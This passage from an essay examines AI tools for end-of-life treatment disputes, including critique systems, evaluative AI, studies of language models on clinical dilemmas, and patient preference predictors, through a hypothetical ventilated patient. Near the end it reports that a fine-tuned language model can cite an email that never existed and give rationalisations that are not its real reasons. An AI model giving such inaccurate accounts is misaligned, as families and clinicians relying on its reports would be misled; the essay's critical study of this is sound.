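Suppose the consultant enters his plan to stop the ventilator today. Besides the doubt about sedatives, the system might raise his colleague's forecast of one in four and note that nobody has asked Claire how her mother felt about her life after chemotherapy. Claire could enter her plan to "continue treatment" too. The system might point out that she hasn't given a date or sign at which she would reconsider, or mentioned the nursing home. If Claire couldn't use the system, only the doctors would come to the family meeting with a plan they had already corrected.

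*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) illustrates this kind of help by contrasting two imaginary friends. Bluster always announces an answer and then defends it. Prudence asks what you propose, gives you evidence for and against it, and never supplies an answer. In a survey of the audience at a talk, all but three of more than 100 people preferred Prudence, but that preference doesn't show that Prudence's kind of advice improves decisions.

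In a study of trainee anaesthetists that Miller cites, those who fixed on one idea did poorly, and those who kept every possibility open did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it. A system that criticises plans would supply that evidence.

People can check many of the software's criticisms without trusting it. For example, anyone on the team can look up when Marsh last had a sedative. But if the criticism is that the plan gives too little weight to her choice of chemotherapy, there is nothing to look up, and somebody has to judge whether the criticism is right.

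If people enter their plan first, it may also influence the system's criticism. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) names this problem in its title. The paper instructs its AI system to pause before analysing the case and ask inexperienced clinicians whether they want to share their own assessment. If the consultant's entry says that Marsh has "no prospect of recovery", a language model might build its answer around that phrase. As a precaution, the system could analyse the case without the plan, save the result, and only then compare it with the plan.

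### Setting out the case for and against each option

Miller calls his wider proposal evaluative AI. The system narrows the options to the plausible ones, a person picks one to examine, and the system gives the evidence for and against it. The person can also compare any two options. In Miller's example, software for diagnosing skin lesions highlights three of seven possible diagnoses. For one of them, a common skin cancer, it lists the lesion's colour and occasional bleeding as evidence for that diagnosis, and its itchiness and asymmetrical shape as evidence against it.

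For Marsh, a similar screen might look like this.

| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Stop today | Ends the burden of treatment; she said she would hate to live in a nursing home | Irreversible; her doctors' forecasts differ; sedatives may have affected the examination |
| Seven-day trial | May show whether she can follow instructions; the team can still stop afterwards | A week of further burden; the signs may stay unclear |
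| Continue with no set limit | Gives a late recovery the most time; she once accepted harsh treatment at poor odds | The most burden if she never recovers; no agreed point for reconsidering |

The screen gives no recommendation, but its designer has made some choices. The trial is in the middle, which makes it look like a compromise. Stopping has three entries against it, and a reader who counts entries will think worse of that option. The screen doesn't show how much weight to give a remark about a nursing home.

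Miller accepts this last limitation. He lists six things that good decision support should help with, and evaluative AI covers all of them except working out how much the outcomes matter to the people they affect. In the threshold formula, it can help the team estimate p, the chance of an acceptable recovery, but not the benefit B or the burden H. A biopsy can usually confirm the correct diagnosis of a skin lesion, but Claire and the consultant could agree on every entry in the table and still disagree about what to do.

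*An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (2026) describes software that compares treatment pathways and attaches conditions to each, including when a patient is eligible and when doctors should change course. In an offline test, physicians who used it wrote plans that covered more of the relevant clinical requirements, but the test did not measure benefit to patients. For Marsh, such a condition might be "stop if she follows no instructions by day sixteen, with no sedatives for 72 hours". Claire can accept or reject that in advance, which she can't do with a general list of pros and cons.

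### Do people use the evidence?

Evaluative AI is based on the assumption that people will think harder if they see evidence without a recommendation. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, tested this with 375 members of the public in Germany. Each participant saw the personal details of four strangers and estimated the probability that each one earned more than the median income. Accurate estimates earned a bonus of up to £6. Kornowicz randomly assigned participants to five groups and measured their accuracy with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the correct answer, which is 1 if the stranger earned more than the median and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent gives a score of 0.25.

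| Help given | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| The AI's own estimate | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence on both sides, always visible | 0.185 | 56 |
| The AI's estimate and the evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on both sides, on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that evaluative AI made people less accurate. But it had no detectable benefit, and people who used it took longer than those who had no help. About 63 per cent of the evaluative AI group opened the evidence on both sides for all four strangers. When participants explained how they had decided, those without help mentioned an average of 3.1 personal characteristics, compared with 1.6 for those with evaluative AI. Kornowicz suspects that the evaluative AI group relied on the system for some of their thinking,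 even though it gave them no answer to copy.

An earlier experiment on house prices, by Le and colleagues, had the opposite result. As Kornowicz describes it, participants who saw evidence for several possibilities made better decisions without taking longer. Neither task resembles Marsh's case. Miller intends evaluative AI for experts who make rare, important decisions and have time to think, but Kornowicz's participants were laypeople guessing about strangers. The AI in Kornowicz's experiment was also hardly better than unaided participants, so they could gain little from using it.

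Accuracy may also be too crude a measure. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compared recommendations with evaluative AI in an online experiment with 290 people. The two groups performed equally well, but those who saw recommendations needed less evidence to reach a judgement, and so made a different mix of errors. Experts were as susceptible to this effect as novices.

This could matter in intensive care. Suppose a team makes ten mistakes in 100 decisions, five by stopping treatment on patients who would have recovered and five by continuing on patients who would not. With a system that often recommends stopping, the team still makes ten mistakes, but eight come from stopping and two from continuing. A trial that counted only correct decisions would find no difference, even though three more patients died who would have recovered.

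### Adjudicating the dispute

Prince and colleagues discuss several tools that could help settle a disagreement over futility. The most modest is an online platform that combines the patient's history, prognosis and goals with what medicine can achieve, and produces a table showing where the two sides agree and disagree. It would also flag factual errors and unrealistic expectations. Claire might learn that the consultant's forecast is one in ten, not zero, and the consultant might learn that Claire knows her mother may need constant care.

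This could shorten an argument that comes from a misunderstanding. But a platform needs a forecast to identify an unrealistic expectation, and Marsh's doctors disagree about her forecast. If the platform treated one in ten as agreed, it would settle her two doctors' dispute without either of them noticing.

Other programs are designed to propose a settlement. Prince and colleagues describe Family Winner, which asks divorcing couples how much they value each disputed item and then divides the items to suit both. Critics object that it turns feelings into numbers. The program also works only when there are several items to divide, so that one person can keep the house and the other the savings. Claire and the team disagree about a single ventilator, which will be either on or off, so a time-limited trial is about the only compromise available. Another program, ReConsider, helps people restate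 their positions until they agree or accept that they can't. If they don't agree, it draws conclusions like those a judge might draw.

Prince and colleagues' most ambitious idea is to compare a family's request with the values of the local community. A hospital would survey residents about when treatment is worth continuing, and a model would use the answers to assess whether a particular disagreement is reasonable. This would at least make the standard public, whereas a doctor's private sense of what is reasonable can vary from one family to the next.

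Suppose 8 per cent of residents would want ventilation to continue in Marsh's situation. Someone must decide whether a view held by 8 per cent is unreasonable or merely uncommon, and that cut-off is as arbitrary as a 1 per cent cut-off for futility. Prince and colleagues concede that the line is hard to draw. The survey also does not address the legal question in most of the places compared earlier. If Marsh would have wanted ventilation to continue, it is not obvious why other residents' preferences should count against her, unless the real issue is who pays or who else needs the bed.

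An adjudicating system may also add a third side to a dispute. Prince and colleagues recognise this risk and think the effect would depend on the hospital. A hospital that defers to medical opinion might give an accurate model the most weight, while one that puts patients' preferences first might treat the model's forecast as something to discuss with the family. They hope a further view would sometimes help people agree. Claire might see it differently, since the hospital bought the system, chose the survey questions and set the cut-off. The system also differs from a judge, who hears both sides, gives reasons and can be overruled on appeal.

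Prince and colleagues would leave final responsibility with doctors or courts, so the system's finding would come at an early stage of the dispute. But if the finding is that Claire's request is unreasonable, she may have a harder time persuading a committee that reads it. Their article, which they describe as largely theoretical, offers no evidence that any of these tools has resolved a futility dispute.

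### Does judgement need more than calculation?

Some critics think computers should not appraise such decisions at all. Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that a program can decide by following rules but that choosing takes judgement. In his view, judgement about people's lives draws on having lived a human life, with a body, an upbringing and relationships. He concluded that we ought not to give computers certain tasks, even if they could perform them.

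In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith similarly distinguished judgement from what he called reckoning. A system that reckons can process data extremely well. To judge, it would also have to understand that the data are about a real world and may not match it, care about getting that world right, and take responsibility for the result. Smith was writing about the AI of his time and the approaches researchers had proposed by then, and he did not claim that no machine could ever judge.

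Applied to Marsh, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To judge whether her treatment should continue, one must understand what living or dying would mean for her, and be answerable for the conclusion.
2. A computer calculates from records, and it neither understands these things nor answers for anything.
3. A computer therefore cannot judge whether her treatment should continue.
4. People should not give a task that requires judgement to something that cannot judge.

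Most of the public argument is about the second premise. Language models have made it harder to say what doesn't count as "understanding", but the point about responsibility doesn't depend on how well a system writes. Nobody can discipline or sue a program, and it has nothing to lose if Marsh dies unnecessarily.

The first premise matters more to the argument because it defines judging as reaching a conclusion one answers for. An appraisal can be useful without meeting that standard. An anonymous note telling the team to check when Marsh last had a sedative would help even if its writer knew nothing about her and took no responsibility. The best reply to Weizenbaum and Smith is therefore that a system can contribute to a judgement without making one, as long as people supply the understanding and the responsibility. Miller comes close to this when he distinguishes "supporting judgement" from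 "giving judgement".

This reply works well for criticism that people can check, but less well for a rating. If the team chooses the trial because the system scored it higher, and nobody can say why it deserved the higher score, nobody understands the decision when it is made. The reply also doesn't answer Weizenbaum's moral claim. Claire could accept that the software gives useful advice and still find it degrading to have a program judge whether her mother should be kept alive.

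### What language models do with dilemmas

A hospital could use a general language model to appraise treatment decisions, so it matters how such models handle cases on which doctors disagree. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) introduces VALUEPRISM, a test of 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient against his will or discharging him. A language model drafted the cases from published ones, and physicians reviewed 110 drafts and rejected 60.

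Twenty-five American physicians answered each case once, and twelve language models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered each case ten times. Chandak and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy. If a share p of the answers favours one option, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). For ten answers, the entropy is 0 if all are identical, 0.47 if they split nine to one, 0.88 if seven to three, and the maximum of 1 if five to five.

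The physicians' median entropy was 0.855, which corresponds to a split of 18 to 7. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70 per cent of them supported the same option. But 11 of the 12 models had a median entropy of zero, so each gave the same answer all ten times in at least half the cases. The models' answers also did not vary more where the physicians were more divided. The correlation between the two averaged −0.005 and ranged from −0.18 to 0.29 for individual models.

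This doesn't show that a model's answers vary less than a single doctor's, because each physician answered each case only once and might well have given the same answer ten times. The difference appears when many patients rely on the same model. In a case that splits physicians 18 to 7, two of them picked at random will disagree 42 per cent of the time, so a family that asks for a second opinion has a fair chance of hearing another view, whereas asking the same model again will probably produce the same answer.

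The models' explanations mentioned, on average, 86 per cent of the values at stake, counting both sides equally, before recommending one option. A reader might infer from this balance that the decision was close, although the model would have reached the same conclusion every time. When the researchers removed the instruction to choose for ten models, about 99 per cent of answers still recommended one of the two options, so the instruction was not the cause.

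### Inferring values from choices

VALUEPRISM also estimates which values lie behind the choices. Each option has a tag for autonomy, beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. The tag is +1 if the option promotes the value, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. The method subtracts the second option's tags from the first's, multiplies each difference by a weight, and adds the results to get the log-odds of choosing the first option.

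Suppose Marsh had clearly said she would want to continue. Continuing might then promote autonomy and violate nonmaleficence, while stopping would do the reverse. The differences are +2 for autonomy, −2 for nonmaleficence and 0 for the other two principles. For someone whose weights are 0.6 on autonomy and 0.2 on nonmaleficence, the log-odds of choosing to continue are 0.6 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.8, or a 69 per cent chance. The researchers know the choices but not the weights, so they find the four weights that best fit all 50 cases.

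They then convert the weights into percentages that add up to 100, which magnifies the differences. Weights of 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 become 53, 25, 11 and 11 per cent, so a weight three times as large as another becomes a percentage nearly five times as large.

As a group, the physicians gave autonomy 43.7 per cent of the weight. Eight of the models were no further from the group's profile than most individual physicians were. The other four, GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro, gave autonomy only 6.1 to 12.8 per cent. A hospital that used one of those four to appraise Claire's request might find that the model regularly gave less weight to a patient's wishes than these physicians would.

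The tags behind these figures are open to dispute. Eight physicians tagged the cases again without seeing the original tags, and pairs of them agreed on 59 per cent of tags on average. With the new tags, only six of the twelve models kept the same top value. The ranking of the models by distance from the physicians changed much less. Claims that a model's priorities differ from this panel's are therefore safer than claims about which value it puts first.

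The test also forces a choice between two options, which limits what it can show about a case like Marsh's. Chandak and colleagues wrote the dilemmas to avoid an obvious third option and to make waiting difficult. That excludes a time-limited trial of treatment, which Claire and the consultant might both accept. The physicians were volunteers, mostly from academic medical centres. Developers have since released newer models, which may choose differently.

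### Hesitating in the wrong cases

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models decline to choose, as people sometimes do, when two patients need one kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. When required to choose, people went against the majority in 17 per cent of answers, and the models did so in 0.2 to 6 per cent.

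The researchers then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it in nearly every scenario, but the models rarely did. Replacing the coin with "I need more information" or "Both patients deserve the kidney" made little difference.

Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on the decisions of 132 people, some of whom had chosen to flip the coin. None of the models had flipped the coin before training, and afterwards they flipped it often. But more than 60 per cent of their flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they did not flip the coin in more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had. If developers trained a system in this way to label some decisions "finely balanced", doctors could not assume that it had labelled the right ones.

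The kidney cases are far simpler than real allocation, and the study used older models such as GPT-4o. Still, both experiments suggest that a hospital should not take a model's firm answer as a sign that doctors would agree. To show disagreement among doctors, the hospital would need another source, such as the display of peers' choices that Thoral and colleagues built in Amsterdam.

### Advice, reasons and authority

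Byrnes and Robinson (2025), in *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations*, oppose software that would replace a hospital's clinical ethicist. Such programs would learn from cases that ethicists have labelled permissible or problematic, then judge new ones.

Their objection about transparency draws on a real case. A 17-year-old who had been HIV positive since birth began refusing his drugs in hospital. His nurses were torn between letting him go without treatment and forcing it on him. The ethicist explained that forcing a single life-saving dose can be right, but that this patient would have to be forced twice a day, indefinitely, and that the drugs could help him in the long term only if he cooperated. A program might have reached the same verdict and reported that autonomy outweighed health. Byrnes and Robinson compare that explanation to explaining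 a football result by saying that the winners scored more.

A chatbot could write a fuller explanation, but they reply that it would be a rationalisation, because the reasons it gave would not be the ones that produced the verdict. This objection is strong when staff are supposed to trust the verdict, but weaker when the system only criticises a plan. If a program had pointed out to the nurses that they would need to use force twice a day for years, they could have seen for themselves why that mattered, regardless of how the program came to write it.

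The objection about authority is that the system's advice adds nothing if staff may ignore it, because they will follow it only when they already agree, and that nothing protects the patient from wrong advice if staff must follow it.

The first half of the dilemma is too strong, because advice can influence people without binding them, as it did in the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues. But the advice did not significantly improve decisions in that experiment, so Byrnes and Robinson are right to ask what a hospital would gain from it.

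They think human ethicists avoid the dilemma because, in a consultation, the ethicist gives reasons that the doctor has to answer, and the doctor can add details that don't fit on a form. A conversational system could also take in such details, but its verdict might not change much. When Chandak and colleagues reversed the value-laden sentences in their cases, three models changed their choice only 23 per cent of the time on average, compared with less than 9 per cent when the researchers merely reworded them. Some of that consistency may be justified, since the medical facts stayed the same. Claire would still want to know whether anything she said about her mother could change the result.

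### When a verdict becomes an order

A hospital can call a system advisory and still make it hard for doctors to go against its scores. Suppose the system scores the seven-day trial at 81 and stopping today at 46. The consultant still has the right to decide, but if he must write a justification for stopping and not for a trial, he has a reason to choose the trial whenever he is busy. He has another reason if a manager reviews how often each doctor departs from the scores.

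Hospitals can check whether a system is directing treatment decisions by looking at the cases where independent reviewers think it was wrong. If the team usually followed the system in those cases, and similar teams without it usually chose better, the system was directing decisions, regardless of the official policy. Hospitals can't tell this from how often doctors agree with the system, because both may simply be right.

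Some designs make this less likely, though each has a drawback:

- **People record their own plan first.** This weakens the pull of bad advice, but of good advice too. In experiments that Miller cites, this and other ways of delaying a recommendation did not significantly improve people's overall performance, and participants disliked them the most.
- **The system presents several options.** This avoids fixing attention on one, but the physicians in the sepsis experiment were drawn to the options on the screen even when they were poor. The team and Claire should therefore be able to add an option and have the system examine it in the same way.
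- **The screen shows dissent.** A hospital could consult several models, since Chandak and colleagues found no significant difference between the variety of values among models and the variety among physicians. But whoever picks the models also picks the range of values, and an average of their answers would hide the dissent again.
- **The system gives no overall score.** A score of 81 combines the chance of recovery with a view of what recovery is worth, and the reader can't separate them. Without a score, the team has to do that weighing itself, and it may do so badly or skip the evidence, as many of Kornowicz's participants did.

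A system can also help without ranking the options. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), clinicians thinking aloud used information from AI to interpret measurements, assess the patient's overall state, and form and evaluate plans. Some resisted having AI in the process at all.

Most of these safeguards take time. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) accepts that evaluative AI demands more mental effort than a recommendation, but argues that this can be worthwhile when the stakes are high and people have time to explore the options. Marsh's team has days to read both sides and talk to Claire. A doctor with ten minutes to decide which of two patients gets the last intensive care bed will be more tempted to look for a single number.

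## Can a system say what an incapacitated patient would have wanted?

A list of evidence may improve the argument between Claire and the consultant, but it can't supply Marsh's own answer, which they need most. Substituted judgment requires Claire to work out that answer from what she knows of her mother. Researchers have proposed several kinds of software to help with this. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (Ferrario, 2025) describes a "race for Px" in which each new predictor is more personal than the last. A predictor is worth using only if it adds something to what relatives already know.

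### How often relatives are right

The usual figure for how accurately relatives predict a patient's wishes comes from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), in which David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler pooled 16 studies. The studies asked patients which treatments they would want in hypothetical illnesses, and asked their surrogates to predict the answers. Across 2,595 pairs and 151 scenarios, the surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had already discussed treatment with them. In England, Marsh could have given Claire a legal right to decide by formally appointing her, but on this evidence the appointment would not have made Claire better at predicting her mother's wishes.

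How good the relatives' 68 per cent accuracy is depends on how the patients' answers were split. On a yes-or-no question, a coin toss is right half the time. If 70 per cent of patients would refuse a treatment, guessing at random but predicting refusal for 70 per cent of them would be right 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Always predicting refusal would be right 70 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the relatives, and would require no knowledge of the patients. A useful predictor therefore has to be more accurate than both the relatives and this simple rule. The rule would also be wrong about every patient who wanted treatment, which its overall accuracy would not show.

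A surrogate can make the wrong choice by misjudging what the patient would want, or by judging it correctly and choosing something else. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, mention emotional needs, money and the surrogate's own values as possible influences. A daughter might know that her mother would refuse treatment and still be unable to agree to stop it. Studies that only ask relatives to predict the patient's answer would miss this second kind of error. They also can't show how often relatives choose wrongly in hospital, where more is at stake and doctors can answer questions.

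The patient's own answer can change too. When researchers repeat hypothetical questions after a few months, some people answer differently, especially in difficult scenarios. If Marsh changed one answer in five over a year, and Claire remembered last year's answers perfectly, she would still get a fifth of them wrong in a test this year. Software faces the same limit, so accuracy near 100 per cent would be a reason to suspect the test.

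### Predicting from similar people

Rid and Wendler's patient preference predictor (PPP) would rely on a large survey. As Funer and Hempeler explain, participants would report their age, religion, education, health, attitudes and relevant experiences, and what treatment they would want in imagined situations. A statistical model would estimate how these characteristics relate to treatment choices. Staff would enter an incapacitated patient's characteristics and the decision she faces, and the model would return the probability that she would want the treatment.

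Suppose such a survey includes 1,000 women of about Marsh's age and background, and 650 of them would refuse further ventilation in her condition. The PPP gives a 65 per cent chance that she would refuse. If doctors treated every woman in the group accordingly, they would go against the wishes of 350. Now suppose the survey also recorded whether each woman had been through a serious illness:

| Women surveyed | Would refuse | Would continue | Prediction | Correct |
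|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 with an earlier serious illness | 200 | 300 | Continue | 300 |
| 500 without one | 450 | 50 | Refuse | 450 |

The model is now right for 750 women instead of 650. Because Marsh has had cancer, its prediction for her changes from refusing treatment to continuing it. A PPP's accuracy depends on how much people with the same characteristics agree, and adding a characteristic helps only if it separates those who would refuse from those who would not. The designer's choice of questions can reverse the prediction for a patient without anyone learning anything new about her.

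Starke, Jox and colleagues published a test of a machine-learning version in 2025. Earp and colleagues quote its average accuracy as "up to 70.6%" and describe it as a preliminary version of the more personal predictor they want to build. Starke and colleagues compared its accuracy with typical figures for surrogates in earlier studies. It would be fairer to ask the participants' own relatives the same questions, because the software would have an advantage if its questions were easier than those in the earlier studies. The result also needs comparing with the score from always predicting the more common answer.

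### Predicting from the patient's own words

Earp and colleagues propose building a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) by fine-tuning an existing language model, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts, in this case ones by or about the patient. For Marsh, these might include her emails, medical records, social media posts and answers to an interview about her values. Staff would then describe her condition to the model and ask what she would want. The developers could give some texts more influence by training the model on them more times, and patients could say beforehand which sources to use.

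Another method puts the patient's information into the prompt without retraining the model. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), participants stated their preferences and worked through five scenarios about cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) with an agent built on GPT-4o. The software added their answers from each round to the next prompt, so the agent seemed to learn about them. For each scenario, it returned its reasoning, a recommended decision, reasons for that decision, and a yes or no to resuscitation.

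A language model may give a fluent answer that differs from what the patient would have wanted. Earp and colleagues cite a study by Nolan and colleagues in which language models produced medically reasonable recommendations from simulated clinical notes and profiles of patients' values. In Marsh's case, stopping, continuing and a time-limited trial could all be medically reasonable, so a reasonable recommendation wouldn't show that the model had picked the option she would want. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) reports a pilot experiment in which clinical language models differed in the values they favoured by default and in how far they responded to a patient's stated preferences. Two hospitals that gave different models the same account of Marsh's values might therefore get different recommendations. The pilot used only English prompts and American clinical norms, and its method for classifying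 models' responses still needs outside validation.

*Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences* describes a test of whether GPT-4 could predict the choices of 50 synthetic patients, whose answers the researchers derived from a real experiment on cancer care. Each patient answered 48 questions, choosing between two treatments that differed in expected survival, long-term survival, health limitations and cost. GPT-4 received some of a patient's answers and had to predict others. Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, reports an average accuracy of 70.5 per cent. In a separate experiment, accuracy was 53 per cent with five sample answers, barely better than chance, and rose to 64 per cent with ten before levelling off.

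Accuracy of about 70 per cent looks as good as a relative's, but the patients may have been unusually easy to predict. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues note in *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* that the people in the data had similar preferences, and that it was unclear whether language models could predict the preferences of individuals who differ. If nearly everyone prefers longer survival at lower cost, a model can score well by predicting the average patient's choice every time. Marsh needs a predictor that would detect unusual preferences if she had them.

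Dickerson and colleagues found little sign of this ability in their kidney experiments. Giving language models examples of one person's choices produced little or no systematic improvement in their predictions of that person's other choices. A small neural network trained on the same 20 examples correctly predicted 82 per cent of choices when people had to pick a patient, and 76 per cent when they could also decline to choose. The examples therefore contained enough information about the person, but the language models failed to use it. Choosing between two kidney patients is much simpler than deciding about one's own death, but the result is a reason to test simple methods alongside a P4 before assuming that a larger model will predict a patient's choices better.

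Earp and colleagues are more hopeful because of a study by researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind, who interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each. Language models given the interviews then answered a social survey as those people would. Earp and colleagues cite a result of about 85 per cent and suggest that similar accuracy on medical questions would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But they explain elsewhere in the article that the 85 per cent is relative to how consistently participants answered the same survey two weeks later. If people repeated 80 per cent of their answers, a model scoring 85 per cent would match only 68 per cent of their answers. The 85 per cent therefore isn't directly comparable with the surrogates' 68 per cent. Nor does this example show that the models are as accurate as relatives, because the survey didn't ask about treatment.

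In April 2026, Earp and colleagues wrote that they had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of their P4. The version described in NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* learns from structured scenarios instead of old messages. It tracks how a person's priorities, such as longevity, comfort, independence and the burden on others, shift with the circumstances. Scenarios have one clear advantage over old messages, because the person knows her answers may affect her treatment.

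### Why nobody can check the answer

All these accuracy figures come from people, real or simulated, whose answers the researchers already had, so they don't show that a predictor was right about someone like Marsh, who can't answer. In *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025) found no working prototype that could predict patients' preferences in clinical practice.

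A hospital trial wouldn't fully solve the problem. If Marsh dies, nobody can ask her whether the prediction was right. If she recovers, her illness may have changed her, and Earp and colleagues accept that her answer may then differ from the one she would have given before. Survivors are also a selected group. People who are alive because treatment continued may be more likely to say they wanted it, and the trial can't ask those who died slowly in intensive care and would have bitterly regretted it.

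Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are close to losing capacity. Researchers would record these patients' preferences, have the predictor infer them from older information, and ask the patients again if they recover. Relatives could make predictions for the same patients. This would be a much better test than a survey of healthy people, though patients who can be interviewed just before losing capacity may differ from people whose hearts stop at home.

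Another question is whether the predictor should aim for the choice a patient would make or the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values. If a man with capacity would refuse intravenous drugs only because he is terrified of needles, a perfect prediction of his choice is "refuse". Earp and colleagues, agreeing with the critic Schwan, would prefer the P4 to identify the treatment that fits his deeper values, so they would not reject the drugs because of this fear. But the usual tests compare predictions with what people say they would choose. A P4 that discounted the fear would score worse, and developers who trained it to score better would be teaching it to reproduce choices based on fear. Somebody would also have to decide which of Marsh's choices reflected her values and which reflected fear, and her dread of nursing homes could be either.

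### A statistic about other women

Some critics would reject a PPP even if it were more accurate than Claire. Marsh's age and education are not reasons she would give for refusing a ventilator. On this view, a surrogate respects a patient by deciding for reasons the patient would endorse, and reaching the same answer through a correlation is not enough.

Earp and colleagues designed the P4 partly to meet this objection, since it would draw on things the patient wrote or did. They also doubt that understanding her reasons is essential. If a family knew that a grandfather wanted no treatment in a coma with less than a 25 per cent chance of full recovery, they could respect his wish without knowing why he held it. That is true of a wish he expressed, but a probability calculated from other people's answers is much weaker evidence of what he wanted, because he may be one of those who disagree.

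The statistic can still help Claire examine her evidence, even though it would be a poor reason to overrule her. If 95 per cent of people with Marsh's background would refuse treatment that Claire is sure her mother would want, Claire has a reason to ask herself why she is so sure. She might have a good answer, such as the chemotherapy.

### A prediction is not a choice

A more basic objection applies to the P4 as well. A prediction only estimates what the patient would have decided, however much of her own writing it draws on, whereas in an advance directive she makes the decision herself. The philosopher Marco Annoni argues that autonomy includes taking part in a decision, so correctly predicting a patient's choice doesn't preserve her autonomy. Funer and Hempeler likewise rank a deliberate statement above any prediction.

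In reply, Earp and colleagues agree that autonomy is more than getting the treatment one prefers, but they treat respect for it as a matter of degree. Following a directive respects autonomy most, and deciding by the patient's known values respects it more than ignoring them does. This is a good answer in Marsh's case, because she has no directive and Claire's guess is not her mother's choice either. The objection shows that a prediction should rank below a directive, but it can't show whether Claire or a P4 would guess better.

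The P4 raises the question of where to spend money. Funer and Hempeler want more investment in digital tools that help people discuss and record their wishes while they can. Mertes, another critic, considers the P4 needlessly elaborate when a simple advance directive would do the job. Earp and colleagues point out that people have promoted directives for decades with limited success. They cite a review by Morrison and colleagues that found no evidence that advance care planning influences decisions at the end of life or makes patients more likely to receive the care they want.

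That review is a problem for both sides. If a patient's recorded wishes often make no difference, a prediction of her wishes may not either, because somebody would still have to find it, trust it and act on it, just as with a directive. Before spending heavily on directives or predictors, a hospital should find out why recorded wishes have so little effect. A predictor might help if they are too vague for the decision at hand, but it won't help if staff never open the document.

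*Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* (2020) proposes an application called PrefList that uses prediction to get better directives. Its model chooses questions for a patient based on what it has learned about her. The patient writes the answers, and doctors never see the model's predictions. If Marsh had used something like this after her chemotherapy, one question might have been whether she would accept such treatment again if it left her dependent on others. A model trained mostly on older white men might choose the wrong questions for other people, but they could still give their own answers.

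### Unnecessary or unhelpful?

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a P4 fails no matter what the patient has left behind. If the patient's messages contain relevant evidence of her wishes, people should read the messages themselves. If they don't, the P4 will fill the gap with patterns its underlying model learned from other people, which makes it a PPP that only looks personalized.

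Her example is Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. Suppose that a month earlier Alice wrote to a close friend that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and attached to a machine. A P4 might correctly predict that she would refuse life support. But the message is more useful, because her family can see when she wrote it, to whom, and how serious the conversation was. Fine-tuning discards most of that context. If Alice had never written about anything similar, the P4 would still produce an answer, and her family could not tell that it was based on so little evidence.

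In the hardest version, Alice spent years telling her family that withdrawing life support was a sin, as her church taught. She recently began to doubt this and confided in a friend, but kept repeating her old view at home for fear of being judged. Marchegiani expects a P4 to repeat the view that appears most often in the data. Its developers could weight recent messages more heavily, but that wouldn't help here, because Alice expressed both views recently and in private.

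Marchegiani would build a patient preference retriever instead. It would search the patient's messages for relevant passages and show them word for word, with their dates and sources, under headings for and against treatment. Claire and the doctors would then decide what the passages meant. For Marsh, it might find an email about her chemotherapy, but it would miss the remark about the nursing home if she only said it aloud to Claire. It could therefore give a one-sided picture of her without inventing anything.

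Sorting the passages also requires interpretation. Marchegiani's own illustration lists Alice's registration as an organ donor as evidence against life-sustaining treatment, and her statement that faith is a big part of her life as evidence in favour. Neither inference is reliable, because many registered donors want every chance of survival and religious people disagree about when to stop treatment. The advantage of the retriever is that Claire could see each passage and reject its label.

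The argument is weakest where the patient has left many small clues but no decisive one. If five independent facts about Marsh each pointed to the right answer 60 per cent of the time, following the majority would be right 68 per cent of the time. Claire would struggle to combine such facts by reading, and a retriever might not pick out any of them, so a predictor could help. Marchegiani would answer that the link between these facts and a treatment choice comes from other people's behaviour, which makes it the wrong kind of reason. Someone who rejects statistical evidence altogether should accept her conclusion, but someone who accepts it as weak evidence could use a P4 for the small clues, provided its output shows when it rests on nothing stronger.

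Earp and colleagues say a P4 could also give reasons for people to examine. In their example, it cites an email of 6 June 1990 in which a man called John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate. But Marchegiani points out that there is no reliable way to trace a fine-tuned model's output to a particular text. A language model can also describe an email that never existed. Somebody would have to find John's email to check the citation, and they could then rely on the email instead of the prediction.

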